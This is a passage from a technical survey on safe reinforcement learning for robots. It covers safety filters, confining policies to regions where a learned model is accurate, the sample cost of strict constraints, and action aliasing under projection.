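Without the filter, the policy trained only with a filter did worse than one trained with no protection at all. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty seems to have learned most of its safety from the penalty, since the penalty alone did almost as well. The filter made a clearer difference when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the movement. The combined policy then succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the penalty-only policy. The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters when training on a real machine.

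They then trained a G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps that made a policy trained without the method stumble. This shows that a policy can learn much of a filter's behaviour, but the proof of safety no longer applies once the filter is removed. The 92.7% success rate without the filter, compared with 99.0% with it, gives some idea of how much removing it reduces performance.

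*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) relies more on the filter's corrections. It trains several agents to imitate the safe actions that the filter executed, and gives extra weight to the moments when the filter intervened. It also penalizes violations during training, but only to make the policy more precise at the boundary of the safe set.

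## Can a policy be confined to the region where its model is accurate?

A safety filter keeps a robot away from walls and other hazards that its designer can describe. Designers can use the same idea against model exploitation by treating the edge of the model's accurate region as the hazard. If training never uses the model outside that region, errors there can't raise a policy's score, however large they are.

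### Ending imagined episodes at the edge

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, developed an early method of this kind for learning from recorded data. It alters the learned model as follows:

1. A pair of state and action counts as *known* if the designer can guarantee that the predicted distribution of next states is within α of the real one, in total variation distance. All other pairs are *unknown*.
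2. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit.
3. Each step in HALT has a reward of −κ.

The agent then trains in the altered model as usual. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and κ equals R_max, HALT is at least as bad as any future in the real environment. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the value of entering HALT is −100.

Let J(π) be a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) its return in the altered model. If the model starts episodes in the same states as reality, then

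Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²

Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)² − (2R_max/(1 − γ)) E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment, or infinity if it never does. The first line limits overestimation, and it contains no term for the unknown region. The second line shows the price of this protection, which is that a policy may score far below its true return if it soon enters the unknown region.

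If training finds the best policy in the altered model, that policy's true return is therefore below the optimum by at most

4γR_max α/(1 − γ)² + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) E[γᵀ]

with T now measured for the optimal policy. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the last term is 73 if the optimal policy always reaches an unknown pair at step 100, but only 1.3 if it does so at step 500. If it reaches one at step 100 in just 5% of episodes, the term is 3.7. Small errors inside the known region can matter more. An α of 0.001 already allows a loss of about 40, when returns range from −100 to 100.

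Some of this loss comes from the data rather than the method. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which every method that learns only from the recorded data loses as much as their bound allows, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

Nobody can guarantee that a neural network is accurate at every state-action pair, so the practical version trains four networks and labels a pair unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. On simulated walking robots, training without HALT at first worked about as well as earlier methods, but performance often fell after a few hundred updates. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the altered model never greatly exceeded the real return.

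MOReL averaged 64.4 on twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 36.6 for MOPO, which uses an uncertainty penalty. Lu and colleagues later raised MOPO's average to 65.2 by tuning its settings, so much of the gap may have come from the original settings.

### What counts after the stop

Later methods also stop imagined runs at an uncertainty threshold, but they differ in the value they assign to what would have come next. Ni and colleagues distinguish *termination*, after which all future rewards are zero, from *truncation*, after which the estimated value of continuing still counts. (Usage varies: *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls MOReL's approach truncation, although HALT is an absorbing state.)

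Suppose a run stops at a place where continuing is really worth 5, but the value network estimates 50. The agent's incentive depends on the rule:

| Rule at the boundary | Value after the stop | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| HALT, as in MOReL | −100 | Avoids the boundary |
| Termination | 0 | Avoids the boundary if other options are worth more than 0 |
| Truncation | 50 | Heads for the boundary if 50 beats the other options |

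Truncation restricts how the model is used, but not how the policy behaves. This is why stricter uncertainty limits, though seemingly more cautious, lowered the scores of NEUBAY, the truncation method of Ni and colleagues.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines termination with a penalty. The method trains a function that gives a low "energy" to transitions like those in the data and a high energy to others. An imagined run ends when even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold. Below the threshold, the method subtracts a penalty for disagreement among an ensemble's estimates of future value.

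Their theorem bounds the loss by twice the penalty along the optimal policy's path inside the boundary, plus 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the probability that the optimal policy ever crosses it. The uncertainty estimate needs to cover the model's error only inside the boundary. MOPO's condition is stronger because it must hold everywhere, including far from the data, where ensembles are least reliable.

The method averaged 80.8 on twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO, both of which rely on penalties. The lead over MOBILE is small, and Fang and colleagues tuned the energy threshold and penalty weight separately for each dataset. Removing one part at a time gives a more direct comparison of the two remedies:

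| Dataset | Termination and penalty | Penalty only | Termination only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d, medium | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

The penalty alone did much better than termination alone. Fang and colleagues explain that the boundary lets through some doubtful predictions, whose errors the policy exploits. Another possible explanation is that their imagined runs last at most five steps. Sims and colleagues found that such short runs can inflate values even with a perfect model. A penalty on disagreement about values can suppress that inflation, but termination at unfamiliar transitions doesn't address it.

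### Extending the region with new data

An agent that can collect more data doesn't have to stay within its first boundary. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* describes a system that ends an imagined run if the uncertainty of a single step exceeds one threshold or the total uncertainty so far exceeds another. The second rule stops long runs in which every step passes the first rule but small errors add up. With an uncertainty of 0.1 per step and a total limit of 10, a run can last 100 steps.

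The system trained a policy for the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over unless its motors constantly correct its balance. It repeatedly collected data on the robot, retrained the model, and trained the policy inside the trusted region. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy raced substantially better than a controller that plans ahead at each step. This shows that the approach works on hardware, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty.

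*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar stopping rule while training the model. The method stops multi-step predictions once their uncertainty passes a threshold, and counts only the steps before that point towards the training loss. This may change the model's quality, but it does not restrict a policy.

Stopping imagined runs doesn't prevent the finished policy from entering an unknown region either. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned safety filter that also works in the real environment. For each state, the filter sets a linear limit on the action and enforces it by projection. With a single steering action between −1 and 1, for example, a filter output close to 0 allows almost every action, 0.5 allows only actions of at least 0, and 0.9 allows only those of at least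 0.8.

The filter is trained entirely inside the learned model, where both real failures and entering the uncertain region count as failures. The control policy then collects real data with the filter active. Retraining the model on these data enlarges the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can be less strict.

On a cart-and-pole task and a simulated walking robot, this method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established methods for safe reinforcement learning, with equal or better performance. But it doesn't strictly guarantee safety because, as Eisele and colleagues note, safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region it treats as certain.

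### Allowing only actions that resemble the data

Another family of methods restricts the policy's actions and doesn't need a dynamics model. These methods guard against errors in the value estimates, which can be badly wrong for actions that aren't in the data. Four well-known examples differ in how strictly they enforce the restriction.

- *BCQ* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) trains a generator to imitate the recorded actions in each state. The policy draws several candidates from the generator, adjusts each by a small bounded amount, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.
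- *PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) trains a similar generator, which turns a short code into an action. The policy outputs only the code, within fixed bounds, so every action has to pass through the generator.
- *BEAR* (Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares samples of the policy's actions with samples of recorded ones. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on the distance between them to keep that distance below a limit.
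- *SPOT* (Wu and colleagues, 2022) estimates how likely each action is under the recorded behaviour and adds a fixed-weight term to the training objective that discourages unlikely actions.

BCQ and PLAS restrict the policy structurally, because it can't output an action that the generator can't produce, however high the action's estimated value. BEAR starts from a constraint but enforces it through an adjusted penalty, and SPOT is a soft penalty in practice. BCQ and PLAS still depend on the generator, though. If the recorded drivers passed a pillar on the left or on the right, a code halfway between the two may produce an action that steers into it.

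All four aim to limit the policy to the *support* of the data, meaning the actions that the recorded policy takes with more than negligible probability. A policy can stay within the support without matching the data's distribution. Suppose recorded drivers took the ring road 90% of the time and a faster back road 10%. Always taking the back road has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the recorded policy, so a KL penalty discourages it. A support constraint that allows any action with a recorded probability above 5% permits it without penalty, but still excludes a road that nobody took.

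This freedom is valuable when the recorded behaviour is poor, but rare actions have few records. If the data contain only 20 trips, the back road's high estimate is based on two of them, and an optimiser that selects the highest estimate will often pick an option whose recorded results were merely lucky.

MOReL's known region can be larger than the support of the data, because a model may accurately predict the outcomes of some unrecorded actions. Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with published results for BCQ, BEAR and BRAC. BRAC penalises differences between the policy and the recorded behaviour. The table gives average returns over five datasets for each simulated robot.

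| Robot | BCQ | BEAR | BRAC | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,781 | 2,015 | 2,684 | 3,400 |
| Hopper | 1,603 | 1,476 | 2,036 | 3,640 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,559 | 5,326 | 6,300 | 5,935 |
| Walker2d | 1,959 | 2,536 | 3,090 | 3,330 |

The explicit penalty in BRAC beat both support methods on every robot. On twelve D4RL datasets, however, BEAR's support constraint did better, averaging 39.8 against 29.8 and 31.4 for two versions of BRAC. Most of that difference came from one Hopper dataset, where BEAR scored 96.3 and both versions of BRAC scored below 2. Without that dataset, BEAR and the better version of BRAC nearly tie, averaging 34.7 and 34.2. These results don't show a consistent advantage for support constraints over penalties.

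### When ending the episode becomes attractive

Termination deters the agent only if continuing is worth more than stopping. Suppose the car loses 1 point per minute until it gets home and is 20 minutes away. At γ = 0.99, driving home has a discounted return of −18.2. If a training episode ends when the car enters an unknown street, with no further reward or penalty, the best policy is to turn into the nearest unknown street. The four-legged robot in Singh's audit had a similar incentive and learned to end its episodes immediately.

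MOReL avoids this problem because HALT is worth no more than any other future. Fang and colleagues count no reward after the stop, but they also keep the estimated value of the next state from falling below zero. They do this to make training more stable, but it also prevents stopping from looking better than continuing.

Eisele and colleagues explicitly make their filter's reward positive for staying inside the safe and certain region and negative for leaving it. Each step inside gives 1, and leaving gives −1/(1 − γ) and ends the run. A longer stay therefore always has a higher return. At γ = 0.99, the return is −100 for leaving at once, 27 for leaving after 100 steps, and 100 for never leaving.

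A subtler problem arises when the probability of termination depends on the size of a violation. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to position its gripper in lunar gravity. They used an existing method called *Constraints as Terminations*, which calculates a termination probability δ at each step:

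δ = maxᵢ pᵢ min(1, vᵢ/vᵢᵐᵃˣ)

Here vᵢ is the current violation of constraint i, vᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running estimate of its largest violation, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for it. The method multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. For hard constraints, such as a limit on impact forces, pᵢ is 1, so any violation that reaches vᵢᵐᵃˣ removes all further reward. For soft constraints, such as a speed limit, pᵢ rises to 0.25 during training.

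The factor 1 − δ is a problem because it shrinks penalties along with rewards. Suppose an aggressive movement receives a reward of 1 for the task and a penalty of 3 for its power use. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replace such penalties with a positive reward for low power use, e^(−ψ/μ), where ψ is the power and μ is a scaling constant. The table compares the penalty version with the positive-reward version, with ψ/μ = 3.

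| Reward for the step | No violation | Largest soft violation (δ = 0.25) | Largest hard violation (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 3 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 + e^(−3) | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0 |

In the first row, violating a constraint improves the reward, and the penalty disappears when the violation is largest. Power use tends to be high in the same movements that break limits on torque and joint speed, so the agent can reduce its penalty by moving more violently. In the second row, a violation can only reduce the reward.

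In simulation, the trained robot broke none of its hard constraints and spent up to ten times less time violating soft ones than a robot trained without constraints. This comparison doesn't show how much the positive rewards contributed. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues warn that the soft constraints are strong preferences, not guarantees, because a small violation carries only a small risk of termination and may still be worth it.

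Positive rewards can create the opposite incentive in other tasks. If the car receives a positive reward every minute and the episode ends when it gets home, it may collect more reward by never arriving.

### Making the model accurate where the policy goes

Confinement restricts the policy to suit the model. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, instead improve the model wherever a policy could exploit it. They choose the model that solves

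min over models, max over policies: |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|

where Ĵ(π) is now the return in the model being trained. The best model is the one whose worst misjudgement of any policy is smallest.

Models are ordinarily trained to minimise average prediction error, so they can still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. This training may also waste capacity on details that affect no decision. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which can be left out of the model without making the evaluation of any policy less accurate.

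Searching all policies for the largest misjudgement is provably equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A second learned function, the *critic*, measures the model's error at each step, and that error serves as the reward. The resulting policy tends to go where the model's error is large. The learner collects real data there, retrains the model, and repeats the process, which provably converges under certain conditions. In continuous control experiments, prediction error in the regions that matter for decisions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the model came close to the best possible real performance.

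The approach needs real observations from the places where the model is wrong, so it can't repair a model when no new data can be collected. Visiting those places with a physical robot could also be dangerous. Eisele and colleagues' filter extends the certain region more cautiously, from the inside, but an agent that never leaves that region may take a long time to find a better route beyond it.

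### When the boundary is in the wrong place

MOReL's proof defines the known region by the model's true error, but in practice all these methods set the region's boundary using an estimate of that error. The region therefore includes any errors that the estimate misses, such as plan D's in the earlier table of routes.

The problem may be worse for models that learn from camera images. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied a widely used type that compresses each image into a short description, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. They trained these models on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, and started 50-step imagined runs from both familiar and unfamiliar states. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five networks that predict the next latent state.

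In an ordinary dynamics model, a run from an unfamiliar state tends to become unstable, and uncertainty rises with the error, so a threshold on uncertainty can stop the run. The latent models often drifted back towards familiar states even when the real system would have gone elsewhere. Disagreement then fell while the predictions remained wrong. For example, if a car skids off the road, such a model might soon predict that it is driving normally again.

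A limit on the uncertainty of each step would let these runs continue, because every later step looks familiar. A limit on the accumulated uncertainty would count the uncertain steps at the start but not the error that persists afterwards. Berger and colleagues also found that the models overestimated returns when the familiar states had high rewards. This is likely when the data come from a competent policy, because such a policy mostly visits high-reward states.

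## How much reward and data does strict constraint satisfaction cost?

Even a boundary in the right place can reduce reward, because the best permitted policy may earn less than the best policy overall. It can also increase the data required, because the agent needs evidence that a policy stays within the boundary. Theorists have worked out how much data is needed most precisely for CMDPs, which limit an expected cost.

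### Two standards of success

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two standards for a learned policy π̂. Both let its return fall short of the best permitted return J* by a small amount ε. They differ in how they treat the limit b on expected cost:

- *Relaxed feasibility* allows a small violation: J(π̂) ≥ J* − ε and C(π̂) ≤ b + ε.
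- *Strict feasibility* allows none: J(π̂) ≥ J* − ε and C(π̂) ≤ b.

Both standards apply to the average cost, not to single drives.

Vaswani and colleagues give the agent a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen pair of state and action. The agent therefore doesn't have to travel to a state to learn about it. With S states, A actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1, their algorithm meets each standard with high probability after about this many samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

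- Relaxed: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)
- Strict: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the largest available margin. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The strict figure is higher by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². Vaswani and colleagues prove that, when γ is close to 1 and ε is small, there are problems on which every algorithm that meets the strict standard needs that many samples.

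The table compares the two for 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return.

| Margin ζ | Samples, relaxed | Samples, strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 100 |
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 1,000,000 |

The absolute numbers are unreliable because constants are missing, but the ratios show the pattern. The margin can reach its maximum of 100 only if the constraint excludes nothing.

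### Why a small margin requires finer estimates

Suppose a fast policy has a return of 100 and an expected cost exactly at the limit, while a cautious policy has a return of 0 and an expected cost ζ below the limit. The agent can only estimate these costs, so to be sure of meeting the real limit, it has to aim for a limit stricter by a margin Δ large enough to cover the estimation error. Without this margin, the agent would tend to choose policies whose cost its model underestimates, just as it tends to choose policies whose reward the model overestimates.

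The agent can meet the stricter limit by following the cautious policy with probability Δ/ζ, which lowers its return by 100Δ/ζ. To keep that loss to at most 1, it needs Δ ≤ ζ/100, so it has to know the costs to within 0.1 when ζ = 10 and to within 0.001 when ζ = 0.1. Under the relaxed standard, an error of about 1 is acceptable in both cases. Estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so an estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times the data.

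In general, the agent has to estimate the cost to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ. The optimal multiplier is the return lost per unit of tightening, so the same worst case produced the earlier bound on it, 1/(ζ(1 − γ)).

A designer can also give up reward instead of collecting more data, by using the relaxed method with a limit of b − ε. The resulting policy satisfies the real limit b. At ζ = 10 in the example, this takes no more data than the relaxed standard but can lower the return by another 10 points. If ζ is below 1, this doesn't work because no policy can meet the tightened limit.

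### Other settings

Robots usually can't sample from arbitrary states. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies agents that learn by acting in episodes of T steps. It proves that about SAT³/ε² episodes are enough for relaxed feasibility and SAT⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. These match the known lower bounds, with T in place of 1/(1 − γ), so having to explore adds little to the amount of data the constraint requires.

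The strict guarantee covers only the policy the agent returns at the end, so the agent can still exceed the limit while learning. The method bounds the total excess, but episodes below the limit offset episodes above it in that total.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, replace discounted return with the long-run average per step. Their sample bounds are SA(B + H)/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. B is an upper bound on the expected time before the system settles into the states it will keep visiting, and H is an upper bound on how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost in the long run. The upper bounds on samples require a technical condition on how much future returns vary. Part of the matching lower bound applies only to methods that sample every state-action pair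 equally often.

Strict constraint satisfaction multiplies the data needed by the inverse square of the margin, measured as a fraction of the largest possible margin. A margin of one tenth of the maximum therefore requires 100 times as much data. The same rule holds whether the agent discounts rewards, learns in episodes or maximises a long-run average. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the two standards to problems whose dynamics are linear in known features, where ζ again determines the difficulty.

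Wei and colleagues' method returns a mixture policy, so a robot that draws a bad policy at the start will exceed the limit for as long as it runs.

### Limits that must hold on every run

When a limit applies to every run, finding a good policy can be hard even if the agent knows the environment perfectly. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. "Efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

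McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, summarises the known results. When the limit is on expected cost, a linear programme finds the best randomised policy efficiently. If the policy has to be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard with one such limit, and with two, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. When the limit is on the probability of exceeding a budget, or on the cost of every run, the problem is NP-hard even for randomised policies.

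The difficulty comes from the *knapsack problem*, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose the electric car has 10 units of charge for optional deliveries. Parcel A is worth 66 and uses 6 units, while parcels B and C are each worth 50 and use 5 units. If the car may use at most 10 units *on average*, it should always deliver A, which has the best value per unit, and add B on 80% of trips. Its average reward is 106, but on 80% of trips it needs 11 units and runs out of charge. If it may never use more than 10 units, it should deliver B and C instead, for a reward of 100. The stricter limit therefore lowers the reward by 6 and removes A from the best plan. With 30 parcels, there are about a billion combinations, and no simple rule always finds the best one.

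An *anytime constraint* is stricter still, because the running total must stay within the budget B at every moment. For example, a car with a 10-unit battery can't climb a hill that takes 12 units, even if it would recover 3 on the way down and finish with a net use of 9. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding even a roughly optimal policy under such constraints is NP-hard in general. But if the running total may reach B + ε, for a small ε, the paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a policy at least as good as the best one within B. The algorithm rounds costs down to a coarse grid, which leaves fewer totals to track and never excludes a policy that fits the budget. The result requires that no single cost be extremely large.

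*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for computing nearly optimal deterministic policies under a single constraint, which can limit cost in expectation, on every run or at every moment. The 2025 paper takes the approach that allows a small overrun and extends it to limits on probability and to any fixed number of constraints of different kinds. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly satisfies them all is NP-hard.

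A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractically slow. For one constraint, with costs that vary by at most 1, the 2025 bound on running time grows as T⁷S⁶A/ε³. With T = 100 steps, S = 100 states, A = 10 actions and ε = 1, that is 10²⁷ operations. The bound describes the worst case. In a small knapsack test, the algorithm was faster than a textbook method and almost always stayed within the budget.

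### A perfect filter costs no return

A complete ban on failure is a CMDP with a limit of zero. No policy can have fewer than zero failures, so ζ is also zero and the strict sample bound becomes infinite. Intuitively, no finite number of samples can show that an accident has a probability of exactly zero. Showing this requires knowledge beyond the samples, and a safety filter is one way to supply it.

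In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that such a filter need not reduce the final return. They start from the largest controlled invariant set of safe states, and count an action as safe if it is certain to keep the agent there. A *perfect* filter has two properties:

1. It turns every proposed action into a safe one.
2. It leaves every safe action unchanged.

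The agent then trains in a *filtered MDP*, in which the filter is part of the environment. The theorem guarantees that the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses, and that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered MDP. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered MDP, then running the policy through the same filter is safe and gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

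The last part holds because the filter passes safe actions and converts all others into safe ones, so the agent can bring about exactly the safe actions. The best proposal in each state therefore has the same value as the best safe action. The agent loses nothing by proposing absurd accelerations, as long as the filter turns them into the right ones.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Every training episode starts in the safe set.
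- The dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and also stays the same.
- The learning algorithm explores the filtered environment well enough to converge there.

The most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing one doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables. The theorem also covers only the return at the end of training, not how long training takes.

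The two navigation tasks in the comparison with CPO and ordinary training come from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In them, a robot car receives 40 or 72 sensor readings. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target without touching pillars or walls. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square of walls. The filter simulates a trained backup policy for up to 100 steps and treats a stopped car as safe.

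The filtered agent had no violations in any of its five training runs per task, but the filter's effect on return differed between tasks. On Goal, the filtered agent's return was about the same as that of ordinary training, in which a collision simply ended the episode. CPO needed much longer training to reach that level. On Circle, the filtered agent learned faster than the others and ended with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving near the walls often leads to crashes, so the filter keeps the agent from spending its training on them.

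The main comparison leaves out the 2 million steps used to train the backup policy. The task policies trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks in the same environment, but for a single task it accounts for most of the training. The filter also needs an accurate simulator at every step. It is valid but not necessarily perfect, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the high returns found in the experiments.

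### When the filter is too strict

If a filter blocks some safe actions, the same proof shows only that the agent can match the best policy *that the filter allows*. Suppose the electric car can brake at 5 m/s² but its filter assumes 2.5 m/s². At a distance of d metres from a barrier, the car could safely drive at up to √(10d) m/s, but the filter limits it to √(5d) m/s. This limit is 29% lower than necessary at every distance. At 60 metres, for example, it is 17.3 m/s instead of 24.5 m/s. The theorem puts no general limit on the loss, because the car never gets home if the only route passes through states that the filter wrongly excludes.

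An experiment by Eisele and colleagues supports this. They train their filter with a term that discourages it from restricting actions more than necessary. When they removed this term, the filter still worked well as a safety device, but the control policy performed worse.

The choice of replacement action can also affect the return, because the safe action closest to the proposed one may not be the best for the task. Suppose a robot avoids an obstacle if it brakes by x and steers by y, with x + y ≥ 1, and the loss of future return is x² + 9y². If the proposed action is to do neither, the closest safe action is x = y = 0.5, which loses 2.5. Braking by 0.9 and steering by 0.1 is also safe and loses 0.9.

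Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, weight the projection this way, using the curvature of the estimated value function. They bound the gap between their filter's choice and the best safe action, and in drone simulations their filter lost less value than ordinary projection while keeping the drone safe. This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, because a fully trained policy can learn to propose the best safe action itself. The filter's choice of replacement action therefore matters most while the policy is still learning or if it trained without the filter.

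### Why projection can stop a policy from learning

A filter can make learning harder because it can replace different proposed actions with the same one. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the car's filter turns every acceleration from 0 to +5 m/s² into 0. Suppose gentle braking at −1 m/s² would bring the highest return, but the policy proposes +4. Proposing +3 or +5 would lead to the same motion and reward, so small changes to the proposal don't reveal that braking would be better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

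When an action has several components, aliasing removes only part of the information. If a robot's rightward speed is limited to 1 m/s, proposals of 2 and 3 m/s have the same result, but the robot can still learn how fast to move forwards. The policy learns nothing about changes perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. At a corner, where several limits apply at once, it can lose information in several directions.

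The effect depends on where the designer places the filter. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of an action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that increases this estimate. There are two ways to add a filter:

- *In the environment.* The critic estimates the value of the proposed action. Proposals that the filter maps to the same action have the same true value, so an accurate critic is flat across them and gives the policy no direction. An inaccurate critic may have a slight slope there, which sometimes helps.
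- *In the policy.* The critic estimates the value of the executed action, and training calculates how a change in the proposal would change that action. For a single limit a·u ≥ b that the proposal breaks, this calculation multiplies the gradient by I − aaᵀ/‖a‖², where I is the identity matrix. The result is exactly zero along a, however good or bad the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For algorithms with randomised policies whose critic estimates only the value of a state, such as A2C, even the training updates are identical. The difference appears with deterministic policies, which they trained with TD3 on four simulated tasks. The table gives mean returns over seven training runs, and values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return at the best of four weights (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2).

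| Task | Filter in environment | With a penalty | Filter in policy | With a distance loss | With a penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Driving around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

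Without a remedy, placing the filter in the environment did clearly better than placing it in the policy on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Some runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With a remedy, placing the filter in the policy matched or beat placing it in the environment on every task, according to the paper's statistical tests. However, it took about 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because training has to differentiate through the projection. Returns varied a lot between tests, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

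### The remedy is a penalty

All three remedies are soft penalties. The standard one subtracts w‖u − ũ‖² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, ũ the executed one and w the weight. Proposals of +3 and +5 then no longer have the same value, because +5 is further from the allowed action, and the reward again favours proposals closer to the safe set.

The distance loss adds a similar term directly to the policy's training objective. It depends only on the current step, so it can push a proposal to the edge of the safe set but not further inside. Markgraf and colleagues also introduce a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates total future penalties and can therefore lead the policy to avoid situations where the filter will have to intervene. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on three tasks, where good performance and safety mostly go together, but worse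 on the obstacle course, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set.

The best weight again depends on the task. With the filter in the environment, a weight of w = 2 improved the drone's return from −49.4 to −42.8 and reduced the filter's interventions from 194 to 46 per test, but it lowered the pendulum's return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the obstacle course with A2C, every remedy lowered the average return at every weight.

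Aliasing can also stop learning. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* reports a stalled run on a cart-and-pole task in which the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run, so the policy had almost no gradient to learn from. A penalty on the distance to the allowed set restores the gradient. The paper also considers applying the filter when calculating the critic's targets, but this made training about six times slower.

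*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) likewise adds a loss that pulls proposed actions towards the filtered ones. Its further reason for keeping corrections small is that its filter relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as the correction grows.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training steps that improve task performance and blocks of steps that move the policy's actions towards their projections, instead of adding the two objectives together. This removes the penalty weight, but the designer still has to decide how many steps of each kind to take. The method learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, which is an easier setting than reinforcement learning because the policy's mistakes don't change the data it trains on.

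## What happens when the hard constraint is itself learned from data?

A safety filter built on an exact model of the dynamics protects an agent even if the reward is badly wrong. Engineers often lack an exact model and fit one to recorded data instead. The filter then has its own errors, and as training changes the policy, it may have to evaluate actions unlike any in that data.

### A filter with a learned model

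Kushwaha and Biron study this problem on simulated drones, carts and walking robots in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. A *Koopman* model represents the state as a longer list of numbers, z, whose dynamics are nearly linear. Here z contains the original coordinates and up to 256 nonlinear functions of them. Engineers fit two matrices, A and B, so that Az + Bu approximates the next z after action u. A barrier function h measures the room left before a limit. If h is linear in z, its predicted next value ĥ is linear in the action, so the filter can find the closest allowed action quickly.

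The filter adds a margin m for model error to the barrier condition described earlier:

ĥ(sₜ₊₁) ≥ ρh(sₜ) + m

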